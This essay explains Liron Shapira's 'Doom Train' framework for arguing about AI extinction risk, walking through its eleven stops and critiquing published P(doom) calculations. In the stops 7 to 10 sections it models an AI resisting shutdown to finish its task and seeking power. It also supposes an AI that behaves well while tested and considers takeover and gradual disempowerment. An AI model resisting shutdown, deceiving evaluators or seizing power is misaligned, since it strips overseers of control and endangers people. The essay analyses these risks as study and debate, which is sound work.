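# Liron Shapira's Doom Train: an argument for AI extinction risk and the points where people reject it

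## How the Doom Train began and how it is meant to work

The Doom Train is a framework for arguing about whether artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Liron Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, uses it on Doom Debates, the YouTube show and podcast he has hosted since mid-2024. He pictures the case for extinction as a railway line where each stop is a claim that would defeat the case if true, such as that very intelligent machines are centuries away, or that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also be moral. Guests get off at a claim they accept, and those who accept none stay aboard to the last station, the conclusion that humanity is probably doomed.

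Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches or exceeds people at all significant mental tasks. Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI far more capable than any human at reaching goals. Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its makers or humanity want. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion, and the train is mainly a way to find a guest's cruxes. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, a joint episode of July 2025 with the hosts of the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast, Shapira said he would happily drop the word "intelligence". He fears the power to steer the future, and he watches for an AI that can run a space programme or another country-sized project better than the best humans can.

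### Shapira and his 50%

Shapira got the argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for about two decades that superintelligent AI would by default kill everyone. In 2007, as a 20-year-old student, Shapira read Yudkowsky's posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, the forerunner of the forum LessWrong. He found them convincing but did little about it for some fifteen years, because there seemed to be decades to spare. Shapira says ChatGPT then alarmed him because it appeared to reason flexibly and handle the meanings of words.

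Shapira began by arguing with AI optimists on Twitter, where he debated the hacker George Hotz in August 2023. He also led chants at protests for PauseAI, a volunteer group that wants governments to halt work on the most advanced AI systems. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, a February 2026 talk, he said that other people's podcasts finally led him to start his own show. Prominent guests would dismiss the danger, the host would agree, and he had no platform from which to answer. He wanted his show to make more people aware of the risk of extinction and to be a forum where people with strong views on AI have to defend them. He is an advocate as well as a host, and *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, his 2026 appeal to the viewers who supply almost all of the show's money, gives its mission as lowering P(doom).

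P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or, for some speakers, a comparable permanent loss. Shapira's has been about 50% since the show began, but the date attached to it has changed. In July 2025 he said 50% by 2040, and in February 2026 he gave a timeframe of roughly twenty years. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview recorded about two weeks after the LessOnline gathering of June 2026, he said 50% by 2050. Taken literally, the later date makes his forecast slightly more hopeful, although in another 2026 episode he described his figure as about fifty and "creeping up". The later date changes little because he also put the chance of doom by the early 2030s at 40% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, which means he sees most of the danger in the next few years.

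Shapira's definition of doom covers more than human extinction. In mid-2026 he defined it as humanity permanently losing more than 99% of the value its future could have held. He also offered a version he thought might be cleaner, that the future will contain less value than the present. A guest who expects a few thousand people to survive in a ruined world is therefore still predicting doom.

Such a number is a subjective, or Bayesian, probability, meaning how strongly a person believes a one-off event will happen, as when people bet on prediction markets. It cannot be calculated by counting past extinctions. Shapira argues that these estimates are still meaningful because some people are demonstrably good at forecasting things that have never happened before. That is a fair point, but their track records come from questions that resolve within months or years, and it is unclear how much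 of the skill carries over to forecasting the end of civilisation. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to inform policy. Shapira devoted an episode to rebutting them, and a version of their complaint later became a stop on the train.

Shapira does not claim much precision for his estimate. In the February 2026 talk, he was content with any figure between 10% and 90%. A few months later, he explained that he says 50% largely to distinguish himself from people who say 0.01%, whom he thinks are badly overconfident, and that he does not object to someone saying 12%. The difference between his 50% and another person's 30% therefore means little.

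Shapira said in July 2025 that his P(doom) would rise to something like 75% if superhuman AI were certain to arrive. Assuming that doom can come only through such an AI, this figure and his 50% estimate together imply about a two in three chance that it arrives by 2040 (0.50 divided by 0.75 is roughly 0.67). Of the 50% chance he gives to avoiding doom by then, about 33 points therefore come from superhuman AI not arriving in time, the issue at the train's first stop, and only 17 from it arriving and things turning out well. This fits his statement that his main hope is that humanity pauses or otherwise fails to build superintelligence.

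### From a phrase to a procedure

The image is at least as old as the show, which Shapira originally meant to call "Doom Train". He was interested in how many different positions his guests held, and he did not expect to change their minds.

*Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, My Podcast Data's archive of show notes, dates the first episode to 10 June 2024 and the first use of "doom train" to 22 June. Doom Debates' *Sitemap* for that year lists the 22 June episode ninth. The guest, a listener named Rob, thought a superintelligent AI would suffer from analysis paralysis and never dare to try to defeat humanity, because it would want to be 100% sure of success and could never be more than 99.9% sure. The notes for the episode describe the show as a catalogue of "all the different stops where people get off the 'doom train'". The same sentence appeared in the notes for three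 more episodes over the following two weeks.

At that point the train was a way of describing the show, and little in the notes suggests that it shaped any conversation. That changed over the rest of 2024. In late July a debate with Tilek Mamutov, a software engineer who had spent eleven years at Google X, was billed in its notes as an attempt to find out where he gets off the train and why. By 8 October Shapira was leading Keith Duggar, co-host of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, through a series of "stations", including alignment, whether high intelligence can go with any goal, and whether AIs with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. In December he took the image to someone else's programme, in an interview with Gaëtan Selle of the French channel The Flares that has a chapter of about four minutes called "The Train of Apocalypse".

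A written list of eleven claims followed in June 2025. Since then the train has become a branded segment with a trademark sign after its name. The page for Shapira's debate with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi also includes a song called "1 Way Ticket (to the Doom)".

### The logic of the line

Write P₁ to Pₙ for the premises of the case for doom, and D for the conclusion that doom is likely. The framework rests on one conditional statement:

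(P₁ and P₂ and … and Pₙ) → D

Each stop is the denial of one premise. It follows that anyone who rejects D has to reject at least one of the premises:

not-D → (not-P₁ or not-P₂ or … or not-Pₙ)

In the July 2025 episode, Shapira gave a short version with five stops, each a possible reason to reject the argument. The first is that superintelligence may be a very long way off. The second is that there may be little room above human intelligence, with Einstein already close to the ceiling. The third is that really smart AIs may become moral. The fourth is that they may have no reason to seek power and turn out to be "chill buddies". The fifth is that alignment may be hard, but people will manage it as they have other hard things. Shapira says that someone who believes none of these has passed every stop and is left with a high P(doom).

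The second formula follows logically from the first, so no guest could sensibly object to that step. But a person might accept every premise on the list and still reject the first formula, because something the list leaves out would save us. Rob's paralysed machine is close to being such a case, since it may be superintelligent, hostile and power-seeking and still never act. Shapira can always respond by adding a stop, which is reasonable for a catalogue but weakens the argument. If every new objection becomes a stop, "you must get off somewhere" is true only because the list is extended to fit each objection, and it gives no reason to reconsider to anyone whose objection Shapira has not heard yet.

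Shapira says the train is "a lattice work of arguments" and not really linear. Some stops do come in a natural order, since the morals of a superintelligence matter only if one arrives. But there is more than one route to the last station, and some routes skip stops. The clearest example is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and political roles without any sudden takeover. Shapira calls it "a backup way to fail", and it is the main subject he has changed his mind about through making the show. He used to dismiss worries about mass unemployment because he expected a basic income to leave everyone richer. He now thinks that people whose labour is worth nothing will also lose the means to defend their interests.

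A passenger who gets off because AIs will not seek power has no answer to that. According to the notes to his November 2024 episode, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expects humanity to avoid the scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. He still puts P(doom) at 85%, because he expects a slower extinction through a process he calls industrial dehumanization. An objection at one stop therefore rules out one route to doom, and a person with a low P(doom) needs some reason to rule out all of them. On this point, picturing the argument as a lattice supports Shapira's case more than picturing it as a line.

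The metaphor also assumes, without argument, that the sceptic has to justify himself, because a train passenger needs a reason to get off but none to stay seated. In August 2024 David Pinsof, a social scientist and co-creator of the game Cards Against Humanity, argued that the doomers were the ones piling up questionable assumptions and that he was poking holes in them. Shapira replied in the notes to that episode that doom is the "default expectation" for anyone who understands basic things about intelligence. Both men could be looking at the same list, with Shapira reading it as a set of excuses for getting off and Pinsof as a set of premises that must all hold before doom follows. On the second reading, every addition to the list is one more thing that has to be true. Shapira knew of this difficulty early, since his review of his July 2024 debate with the economist Robin Hanson has a chapter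 on the "Conjunction Argument for Low P(Doom)". The formulas don't establish which reading is right. That depends on how probable each premise is and on how much several half-accepted stops add up to.

### How a ride goes

Shapira usually asks for the guest's P(doom) first, to a jingle sung by robots, and then goes through the stops. He asked Vardi for his number seven minutes in and began the train twenty minutes later. In a 2026 episode with the streamer Destiny, he asked for the number in the third minute, then moved on to whether AI could far surpass people, whether it could destroy them and whether intelligence guarantees morality. At the end of the hour, he asked whether the number had changed.

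Shapira lets people who have thought little about the subject raise objections in any order, but he is more systematic with guests. He compares the result to a spectrograph, which identifies a light source by its pattern of lines, and to a DNA test. He says everyone has their own "doom DNA", the combination of stops at which they would get off.

By his own estimate, more than half of what Shapira says in a debate restates the guest's position in his own words and describes what it would imply in some hypothetical case, so that the guest can correct him. This can take the whole two hours, and he explains why he disagrees only afterward. The approach draws on the ideological Turing test, economist Bryan Caplan's name for showing that you understand a view by arguing for it convincingly. Before meeting Hanson, Shapira spent an entire episode playing Hanson's part against a fellow doomer. He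 also borrows a technique called double crux, in which each side tells the other what would change its mind. Guests rarely do this, and he complains that most of them are evasive.

Guests' P(doom) usually doesn't change either, and in July 2025 Shapira counted a rise of five percentage points as his greatest victory. This is why he defends the episodes as a catalogue of positions. He is not neutral about those positions, though. In the same conversation he called the stops "Hopium", slang for wishful thinking, and seven months later he told a group of video makers that he asks guests why their P(doom) is not above 50% and tries to change their minds.

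Eneasz Brodski, one of the Bayesian Conspiracy hosts, had a more practical complaint. After enough episodes he had "train fatigue" and no longer wanted to ride to the end. He would rather hear a guest's one or two biggest stops argued properly. Shapira conceded the point and said he might find out a guest's main stops beforehand. His May 2026 debate with the fitness influencer Mike Israetel looks like a compromise. Shapira introduced the train after 39 minutes, and the two then spent over an hour on a few disagreements before returning to why Israetel gets off the train. They argued, for example, about whether attack beats defence in cyberwar and whether an AI would gain anything by keeping humans to trade with.

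## The eleven stops in the list of June 2025

Shapira presented all eleven stops on 7 June 2025, in a 28-minute Doom Debates episode called *Poking holes in the AI doom argument*. Each stop is a claim, and he sorted 83 objections under them. According to the timings in the episode notes, he spent about three and a half minutes on the claim that AGI isn't coming soon, a little under three on the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence, and just over a minute on each of the next three. With roughly twenty seconds per objection, the episode mainly lists the objections, and much of his case against them comes from longer debates and solo episodes.

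Several of the eleven stops would not defeat the case for doom alone, even if true. One concerns only dates, one matters only if another stop holds, and the last is about whether anyone can forecast such things at all.

### Stops 1 to 3: what AI will be able to do

In his May 2026 debate with Israetel, Shapira split the argument into "Can it" and "Will it". The first three stops belong to "Can it".

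People who get off at stop 1, the claim that AGI isn't coming soon, often think today's machines lack some essential ingredient. An old version of this view comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that running a program is not the same as understanding. In a five-minute episode a week after the list, Shapira replied that the room is "slow-motion intelligence". On this view the man is only one part of the system, and his slowness hides how much the whole system can do. Searle could be right without weakening the argument for doom, because a machine that outplans people is just as dangerous if it understands nothing. The missing ingredient matters to that argument only if its absence limits what the machine can do.

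Creativity is a better candidate, because its absence would be noticeable. The YouTuber Asian Dad Energy told Shapira that AI merely parrots intelligence and "just can't" produce novel innovations. The show's notes for that episode link to an OpenAI result that disproves a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, a problem he posed in 1946. The claim that AI cannot produce new knowledge is now false, at least in mathematics. Someone can still defend a narrower version of stop 1, that AI will take much longer to learn to run a company or a laboratory. Feedback there is slow, and a computer can't check the answer as it can check each step of a proof.

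At the LessOnline gathering of June 2026, a participant named Federico also objected that humanity is sane and that building such an AI soon would be insane, so it won't happen soon. Shapira (2026), in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, answered that "humanity is generally insane". His own hope for a pause requires some of the sanity he denies here, though that sanity only has to be possible, not likely.

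Stop 1 is the claim that AGI isn't coming soon. At the same session Shapira counted 2032 as "soon", and somebody who expects AGI in 2070 would clearly get off here. That person has a low P(doom) by 2050 but has said nothing about what happens in 2071. A late arrival is a reason to reject a forecast of doom by an earlier date, and it leaves more time for the work that later stops depend on, but it is no reason to think that AGI will be safe when it comes.

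Stop 2 is the claim that AI can't go far beyond human intelligence. Few people think the human brain is the best thinking machine physics allows. It runs on about 20 watts, its signals travel far more slowly than those in a chip, and the birth canal limits its size. The more serious objection is that extra intelligence soon stops adding power. Bryan Cantrill, co-founder of Oxide Computer, holds a version of this view. Doom Debates' *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering* (2025) summarises his talk as arguing that engineering in the physical world is too complex for any AI to do better than teams of human engineers, because success comes from teamwork, character and resilience. Shapira writes in his notes that he completely disagrees.

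Cantrill is right that the physical world limits AI. Engineers learn from prototypes that break, and thinking harder doesn't make concrete set faster. But teamwork is an odd limit to propose, since a company can run thousands of copies of one AI that share what they learn and don't resign. In March 2025 the trader Alexander Campbell argued instead that Gödel's incompleteness theorem stops AI from becoming too powerful. Under the theorem, any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. That limit applies equally to human mathematicians who work within such a system, and it has no bearing on who would win a war.

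The Erdős result is also relevant to stop 2, because an AI settled a question that human mathematicians had left open for decades. This suggests that an AI can be somewhat better than humans in one subject. The case for doom requires that advantage to extend to strategy, persuasion and engineering and to be large enough to be decisive, but it doesn't require a machine that can predict everything.

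Stop 3 is the claim that AI won't be a physical threat. The familiar arguments for it are that a program has no arms or legs and that people can unplug it. Neither argument is strong. A program can pay people to do things and operate any machinery connected to a network. It can also run in many data centres at once, which makes it hard to unplug, and somebody has to notice the danger first.

The better objection here is that AI runs on electricity and chips that people produce, so an AI that killed everybody would soon stop running. Israetel's first debate with Shapira, in May 2025, had a segment on AI's need for human labour. Doomers answer that a patient AI would cooperate until robots could run the power stations and chip factories. That answer is coherent, but it means the threat depends on a great deal of industrial work that people could watch happening. The stops about safeguards and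 pace deal with whether people would object to that work while it was also making them rich.

### Stops 4 to 6: morals, safeguards and pace

Stop 4 is the claim that intelligence yields moral goodness. The counterargument is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence is skill at finding the actions that lead to an outcome, and the same skill works whatever the outcome is. A better chess program finds better moves, but its goal is still to win. Shapira calls his own version of the thesis "goal-completeness", by analogy with Turing-completeness. Just as a Turing-complete computer can run any program, a goal-complete AI could pursue any goal.

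The best case for stop 4 starts from moral realism, the view that there are moral facts just as there are mathematical facts. A superintelligence would discover them, as it discovers other things. But the argument also requires the machine to care about them. A person can know that something is wrong and do it anyway, and it is hard to see why a machine built without human feelings would be less able to. Moral realism by itself is therefore compatible with orthogonality.

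But the orthogonality thesis is weaker than it looks in these arguments. The thesis is that a brilliant and amoral machine is possible, which leaves open how likely we are to build one. A passenger at stop 4 could accept this and still think that the AIs people build will probably come out decent, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, morals included. Shapira's debate with Israetel had a segment on the fact that current AIs are moral, and then one on future AIs with what the show's notes call a "ruthless game-playing flavor". The distinction comes from how developers train models. They first train a model to predict text, which mostly gives it human patterns of thought, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Shapira also discussed the goals that come from each kind of training in *Live Q&A*, a 2026 episode in which he debated orthogonality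 with a viewer. If most of a future model's training rewards winning, the morals of today's chatbots are a poor guide to it. The thesis can't settle how far the earlier training would wear off, which is an empirical question.

Stop 5 is the claim that we have a safe AI development process. It reflects the ordinary engineering view that people build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. This approach has worked for aeroplanes and medicines, and AI companies do test their models and withdraw bad ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical paper, reconstructs a similar argument as the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", according to which people will have chances to step in as AI develops.

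Doomers reply that the method depends on surviving the failures and on seeing them. An AI that can tell when it is being tested may behave well until it no longer has to. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take them back. This was one of the issues in Shapira's May 2025 debate with Himanshu Tyagi, co-founder of the open-source AI platform Sentient.

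A good safety record so far would not settle the matter either. If a process is safe only because the product is weak, it stops being safe as these companies improve the product.

Stop 6 is the claim that AI capabilities will rise at a manageable pace. It overlaps with stop 5, since a slower rise leaves more checkpoints. The opposite view is that AI will take over AI research, each model will build a better one, and progress will escape human control. Shapira and others call this "foom". He said in May 2025 that he expected foom to be rapid, and that early AIs would lose control of later ones.

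A small model shows what the disagreement is about. Let I be all the research effort that has gone into AI so far, and suppose that AI now does the research, at a speed proportional to its own ability. If each doubling of I doubles that ability r times, then, in suitable units:

dI/dt = Iʳ

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and progress explodes. AI still improves if r is below 1, but each doubling takes longer, so there is no runaway. People who get off at stop 6 either expect r to be low because good ideas get harder to find, or think the model leaves out the real bottlenecks, such as building data centres and waiting for experiments to finish.

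We can't determine r from a single success such as the Erdős disproof, which shows that AI can do some original research but not whether each gain in ability makes the next one come sooner. Whether progress is too fast also depends on how quickly people can check and correct what they build, so someone who gets off at stop 6 still needs some of the confidence in developers required at stop 5.

The Erdős result concerns only what AI can do, so it does not affect the stops about morals, motives and alignment. The "Will it" half of the argument still depends mostly on reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

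### Stops 7 to 10: what a superintelligence would do

Stop 7 is the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe. The simplest argument for it is that AIs don't want anything. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) treats goal-directedness as the opening premise of the standard argument and lists reasons to expect it. Goal-directed systems are useful, so companies will pay for them. Training may also produce them unintentionally. And "coherence arguments" suggest that an agent whose choices don't fit any consistent set of preferences will keep making trades that leave it worse off. Shapira thinks the question is already partly answered. In February 2025 he devoted an episode to a paper from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which found that models such as GPT-4 had coherent preferences. He said he had known this was inevitable but not that it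 was already happening. However, a model that prefers one outcome when asked may not work for years to bring it about.

The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain power and resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose an AI values finishing its task at V, and will finish with probability p if it keeps running and q if people switch it off. Avoiding shutdown is then worth (p − q)V to the AI. Since p is larger than q for nearly any task, this is positive whether the task is curing cancer or making paperclips. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it has no survival instinct and no dislike of people.

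Resisting has a cost too. Call it C, which includes the chance of getting caught and any reluctance that training has instilled. The AI resists only if:

(p − q)V > C

Instrumental convergence shows that the left side is positive but doesn't determine C, and the size of C seems to be the crux at stop 7. Someone who gets off here can grant that every AI has some reason to seek power and still expect C to stay high, because the AI has modest goals or strongly dislikes deceiving people. Doomers expect C to shrink as ability grows, since a superintelligence would run little risk of failure. This argument addresses the danger of getting caught but not the AI's reluctance to deceive people. The next stop is about whether people can instil that reluctance so that it lasts.

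Stop 8 is the claim that superalignment, the alignment of superintelligence, is tractable. The most popular argument for it is that alignment is already working. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained toward the kind they prefer, and the results are mostly helpful and polite. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein takes this success as evidence for alignment by default, the idea that AIs will turn out well without any breakthrough. In Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), he and Shapira disagreed about that and about what future AI architectures will be like. Part of the problem is that people can only rate answers they can judge, and a rater who can tell whether a recipe is good probably can't tell whether a superintelligence's plan for the economy is.

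That is why some researchers want to use each generation of AI to align the next one. Shapira rejects this plan in his May 2025 episode *Doom Scenario: Human-Level AI Can't Control Smarter AI*. Even if human-level AI could control smarter AI, each handover would have to be very reliable. If each one preserved the right goals with probability 0.95, ten in a row would do so with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. This figure is only an illustration, and it assumes that nobody catches and repairs a bad handover. If somebody usually does, the chain is much safer, so stop 8 depends on stop 5.

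A tractable problem is one that people can solve, but to survive, they must solve it before someone builds a superintelligence. A passenger could believe that thirty years of work would be enough and still be a doomer, because AI companies won't wait that long.

Stop 9, that we'll enjoy peace once we solve superalignment, gives no reason to reject the case for doom to anyone who thinks superalignment will fail. Stop 8 is also insufficient without stop 9, because a superintelligence that faithfully obeys its owner is only as good as the owner. Roko Mijic, a long-standing member of the LessWrong community, told Shapira in March 2025 that alignment is easy but building superintelligence is still very dangerous because of the chaos and fighting it would cause. He accepts stop 8 but remains on the train.

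The hopeful case for stop 9 is that material abundance would leave much less to fight over, and that superintelligent advisers would help rivals find deals that both prefer to war. But Shapira argued in June 2026 that the balance among aligned superintelligences could itself be lethal. If attacking takes fewer resources than defending, each group with an obedient superintelligence could destroy the others.

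Peace could also go wrong more quietly, through gradual disempowerment. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, co-authored the paper of that name and discussed it on the show in April 2025. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies serve customers because customers have wages to spend. As AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken. Each step can be voluntary, since a firm that keeps slower human managers loses business to one that doesn't. People may end up with no real power even if no AI ever disobeys an order. The strongest reply is that people who own aligned AIs could use them to protect their position, by voting, organising and writing better laws. In an April 2025 episode, the forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen defended the idea that AI could give humans more control. That could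 happen if people see the problem while they still have influence, so the case for stop 9 depends partly on politics.

Stop 10 is the claim that unaligned superintelligence will spare us, which is still open to people who have lost all the earlier arguments. One hope is that the AI would keep humans to study them. Another is that it would trade with us, which Shapira and Israetel debated in 2026 as Ricardo's law. The economist David Ricardo showed that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. For example, an AI might be able to make 100 chips or 100 meals in an hour, and a person 1 chip or 2 meals. To make a meal, the AI gives up one chip and the person gives up half a chip. If the person sells the AI meals for three-quarters of a chip each, both gain.

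The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if each side keeps what it owns. Ricardo's law compares trade with no trade and doesn't cover theft, which is the worry here. In the example, the AI gains half a chip for every hour the person works. It would gain far more by taking the land and energy that keep the person alive if they could instead run a machine that makes 100 chips an hour.

A better argument for stop 10 is that an AI that cared about people even slightly could leave them Earth and give up almost nothing, since the planet catches only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. But the AI would have to care at least that much, and in its early days it might fear that the survivors would build a rival. Sparing people also may not prevent doom as Shapira defines it, which includes the loss of nearly all the future's value. If most of that value lies beyond Earth, people left on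 the planet while an AI takes the stars would still be doomed.

### Stop 11: whether anyone can know

Stop 11, that AI doomerism is bad epistemology, is a claim about method rather than about machines. One objection under this heading is Kapoor and Narayanan's complaint that nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event. Another is that people have always predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong.

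The second objection has a well-known flaw, which is that nobody would be around to observe a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors would see only failed predictions however dangerous their world was. The objection still has some force, because many prophets of doom also predicted famines, wars and collapses that people would have lived through and recorded, and those forecasts often failed too. That is a fair reason to distrust alarming predictions in general, but a weaker reason to reject a particular argument whose steps anyone can examine. The other ten stops are more or less objections to those steps.

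If stop 11 is right and nobody can estimate the risk, then an estimate of 0.01% is as baseless as one of 50%. The claim would undermine Shapira's number, but it wouldn't reduce the risk. To conclude that P(doom) is low, a person would need a further reason to treat safety as the default, and that reason would have to come from one of the earlier stops or from something missing from the list.

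## Turning the stops into a probability

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, debated Shapira before an audience at Manifest, a forecasting festival. He had never worked out a position on all eleven claims, so afterwards he gave nearly every one a probability of being true. He published the results within days in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) and revised them in August 2026 in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

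| Stop | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| 5. We have a safe AI development process | 20% | 30% |
| 6. Capabilities will rise at a manageable pace | treated as part of 5 | treated as part of 5 |
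| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% |
| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 20% |
| 9. After superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| 11. AI doomerism is bad epistemology | no number | no number |

Robins first had to reword some claims. He changed "soon" to "by 2040", and stop 5 to the claim that people would spot a misaligned AGI and prevent it from taking over. He got the 50% for stop 7 by adding the probabilities that the AI has no goals of its own (2%), that it turns out aligned by default (40%), and that it is misaligned but content with a small part of the universe (8%). He called stop 11 true but "mostly irrelevant".

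### One set of answers, two results

The obvious way to combine these numbers is to treat every stop as an exit and multiply the chances of passing each one:

0.85 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.99 ≈ 3.7%

Robins got 30.63%, mainly because of stop 9, which contributes the 0.20 in that product even though it matters only if AI is aligned.

Robins drew his calculation as a flowchart, and the formula here is a reconstruction from his published numbers. Stops 4, 7 and 8 are three ways to end up with an AI that is good, harmless or obedient. All three fail with probability 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.28. In the other 72% of cases, doom comes only if peace fails. In the 28%, it comes if the AI is capable and dangerous enough, people fail to stop it, and it doesn't spare them:

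0.85 × (0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80 × 0.99) ≈ 30.7%

That is within a tenth of a percentage point of his figure, and the gap may be due to slight differences in his June flowchart. With his August 2026 numbers, the same formula gives exactly the 42.22% he published.

Moving one claim therefore makes the answer eight times as large. It also makes stop 9 surprisingly important, because about 12 of the 31 points come from futures in which the AI is aligned or harmless and things still go badly. Robins says his 80% for peace is "based on nothing but vibes".

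*We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington and colleagues (2026), presents an online tool, built on this kind of branching tree, that measures how far the final probability moves when the user changes one input. By the same test, P(doom) in the reconstruction of Robins's 2026 tree oddly depends more on stop 5, that people would catch a rogue AI, than on superalignment. Ten more points of confidence in stop 5 lower P(doom) by 4.7 points, while ten more points on superalignment lower it by only 2.9, because an aligned AI still carries a 20% risk. Even if superalignment were certain to succeed, P(doom) would still be 19%.

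### The Bayes factors

Robins did not believe his 30.63%, so he multiplied it by three "Bayes factors": 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had all failed; 0.2 because superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) put the risk at about 0.12%; and 0.6 because AI developers and senior officials were not acting as if they expected to die.

0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 2.76%

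A Bayes factor is the probability of seeing some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes factors multiply odds, but Robins used them to multiply a probability. A probability of 0.3063 corresponds to odds of about 0.442. Multiplying those odds by the three factors gives 0.0397, or a probability of about 3.8%.

The mistake changes the result by only a percentage point here, but it matters more for anyone who starts with a higher probability. The three factors multiply to 0.09, so on Robins's method a person who was certain of doom would come out at 9%. A commenter on the post named Jason noticed that the eleven stops could therefore only move the answer between 0% and 9%. He guessed that Robins might have picked other factors if the first calculation had given a different result. Robins had expected something between 1% and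 5% before he started. He said he had not aimed for that range, but the factors were mostly what brought his answer into it.

A paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned agents soon led Robins to cut his estimate of the chance of alignment by default from 40% to 15%. This raised his baseline to about 37.5% and his final figure to 3.38%. The two men went through the stops again in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, an episode published in July 2025, in which Shapira accepted most of Robins's numbers for the stops and concentrated on the factors.

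Shapira's best argument was that survivors see only failed prophecies of doom, however dangerous their world is, so surviving so far has a Bayes factor of 1 and isn't evidence either way. Robins agreed that his 0.75 wasn't proper Bayesian reasoning, but raised it only to 0.8. On superforecasters, Shapira cited a report that Samotsvety, a well-known forecasting group, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32%. On insiders, he read out endorsements by former US security officials of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Robins moved the superforecaster factor to 0.4 and the insider factor to 0.7, and his P(doom) rose from about 3% to 8%.

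Shapira was delighted and likened the change to a jump from 50% to more than 90%, which overstates it. The odds rose by a factor of about 2.8, which would take 50% to 74%. But if Robins had applied his new factors to odds, he would have ended at about 12%. Robins had also said that he could be argued down from 30% to 15% or 20% on whether intelligence yields morality, but the 8% came entirely from the factors.

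Shapira also objected to multiplying his stops together. He didn't think they were independent enough, and he said a realistic version might need 11,000 of them. He added that he could invent factors that pushed the other way, such as the Earth's record of mass extinctions. Robins agreed that the result deserved little confidence and put his 95% error bars at roughly 0.1% to 80% or 90%.

By August 2026 Robins was calling his use of the factors "completely wrong". He dropped two of them and replaced the third with a weighted average. In a survey from that spring, the median superforecaster gave a 0.88% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Robins gave that figure 60% of the weight and his own 42.22% the rest:

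0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% ≈ 17.42%

He no longer deferred to them as much, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale matters a great deal, since averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights gives about 5%.

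So most of the rise from 3.38% to 17.42% comes from the new average rather than from a change in how dangerous Robins thinks AI is. If he had used the new average in June 2025, with his baseline of 37.5%, he would have got about 15.5%. Changing his mind about the stops added only about two of the fourteen points.

### Many small chances of survival

Imagine a passenger who thinks each of the eleven stops has a 15% chance of being true, independently of the others. At every stop Shapira asks whether she gets off, and every time she says that the claim is probably false. She reaches the end of the line with a P(doom) of:

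0.85¹¹ ≈ 17%

She never got off the train, yet she still expects humanity to survive, at odds of about five to one. This is a serious problem for using the train to explain low estimates, because asking where someone gets off assumes that they get off somewhere.

Richard Hanania, a political commentator who heads the Center for the Study of Partisanship and Ideology, makes this his whole case. *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* lists eight arguments against doom and gives them probabilities that Hanania says he made up. They range from 10%, for arguments such as that AI will be benevolent, to 35%, for arguments such as that AI research will stagnate. No single argument is likely to be right, but the chance that all eight fail, which is his P(doom) on these numbers, is only 12%. He then estimates a 4% chance that AI is an existential risk and that people can do something about it, a figure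 that can be mistaken for his P(doom).

Hanania concedes that his third argument, that power-seeking would have to be programmed in, may be part of his second, that alignment is easy. He also thinks two of his arguments about intelligence are closely related. Merging both pairs, and keeping the higher probability from each, raises P(doom) from 12% to 22%. He replies, correctly, that there are more ways to split arguments than to combine them, but splitting an argument doesn't make it more likely to be right. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, listing five ways it might be easy should divide the 30% among them without changing the total.

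Hanania came on the show in late June 2025. In that episode, *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, Shapira spent about 43 minutes taking seven of the eight arguments one at a time. This doesn't answer Hanania, who never said that any one of them was strong. To do that, Shapira would have to push the probabilities of nearly all of them close to zero, or show that the arguments fail together.

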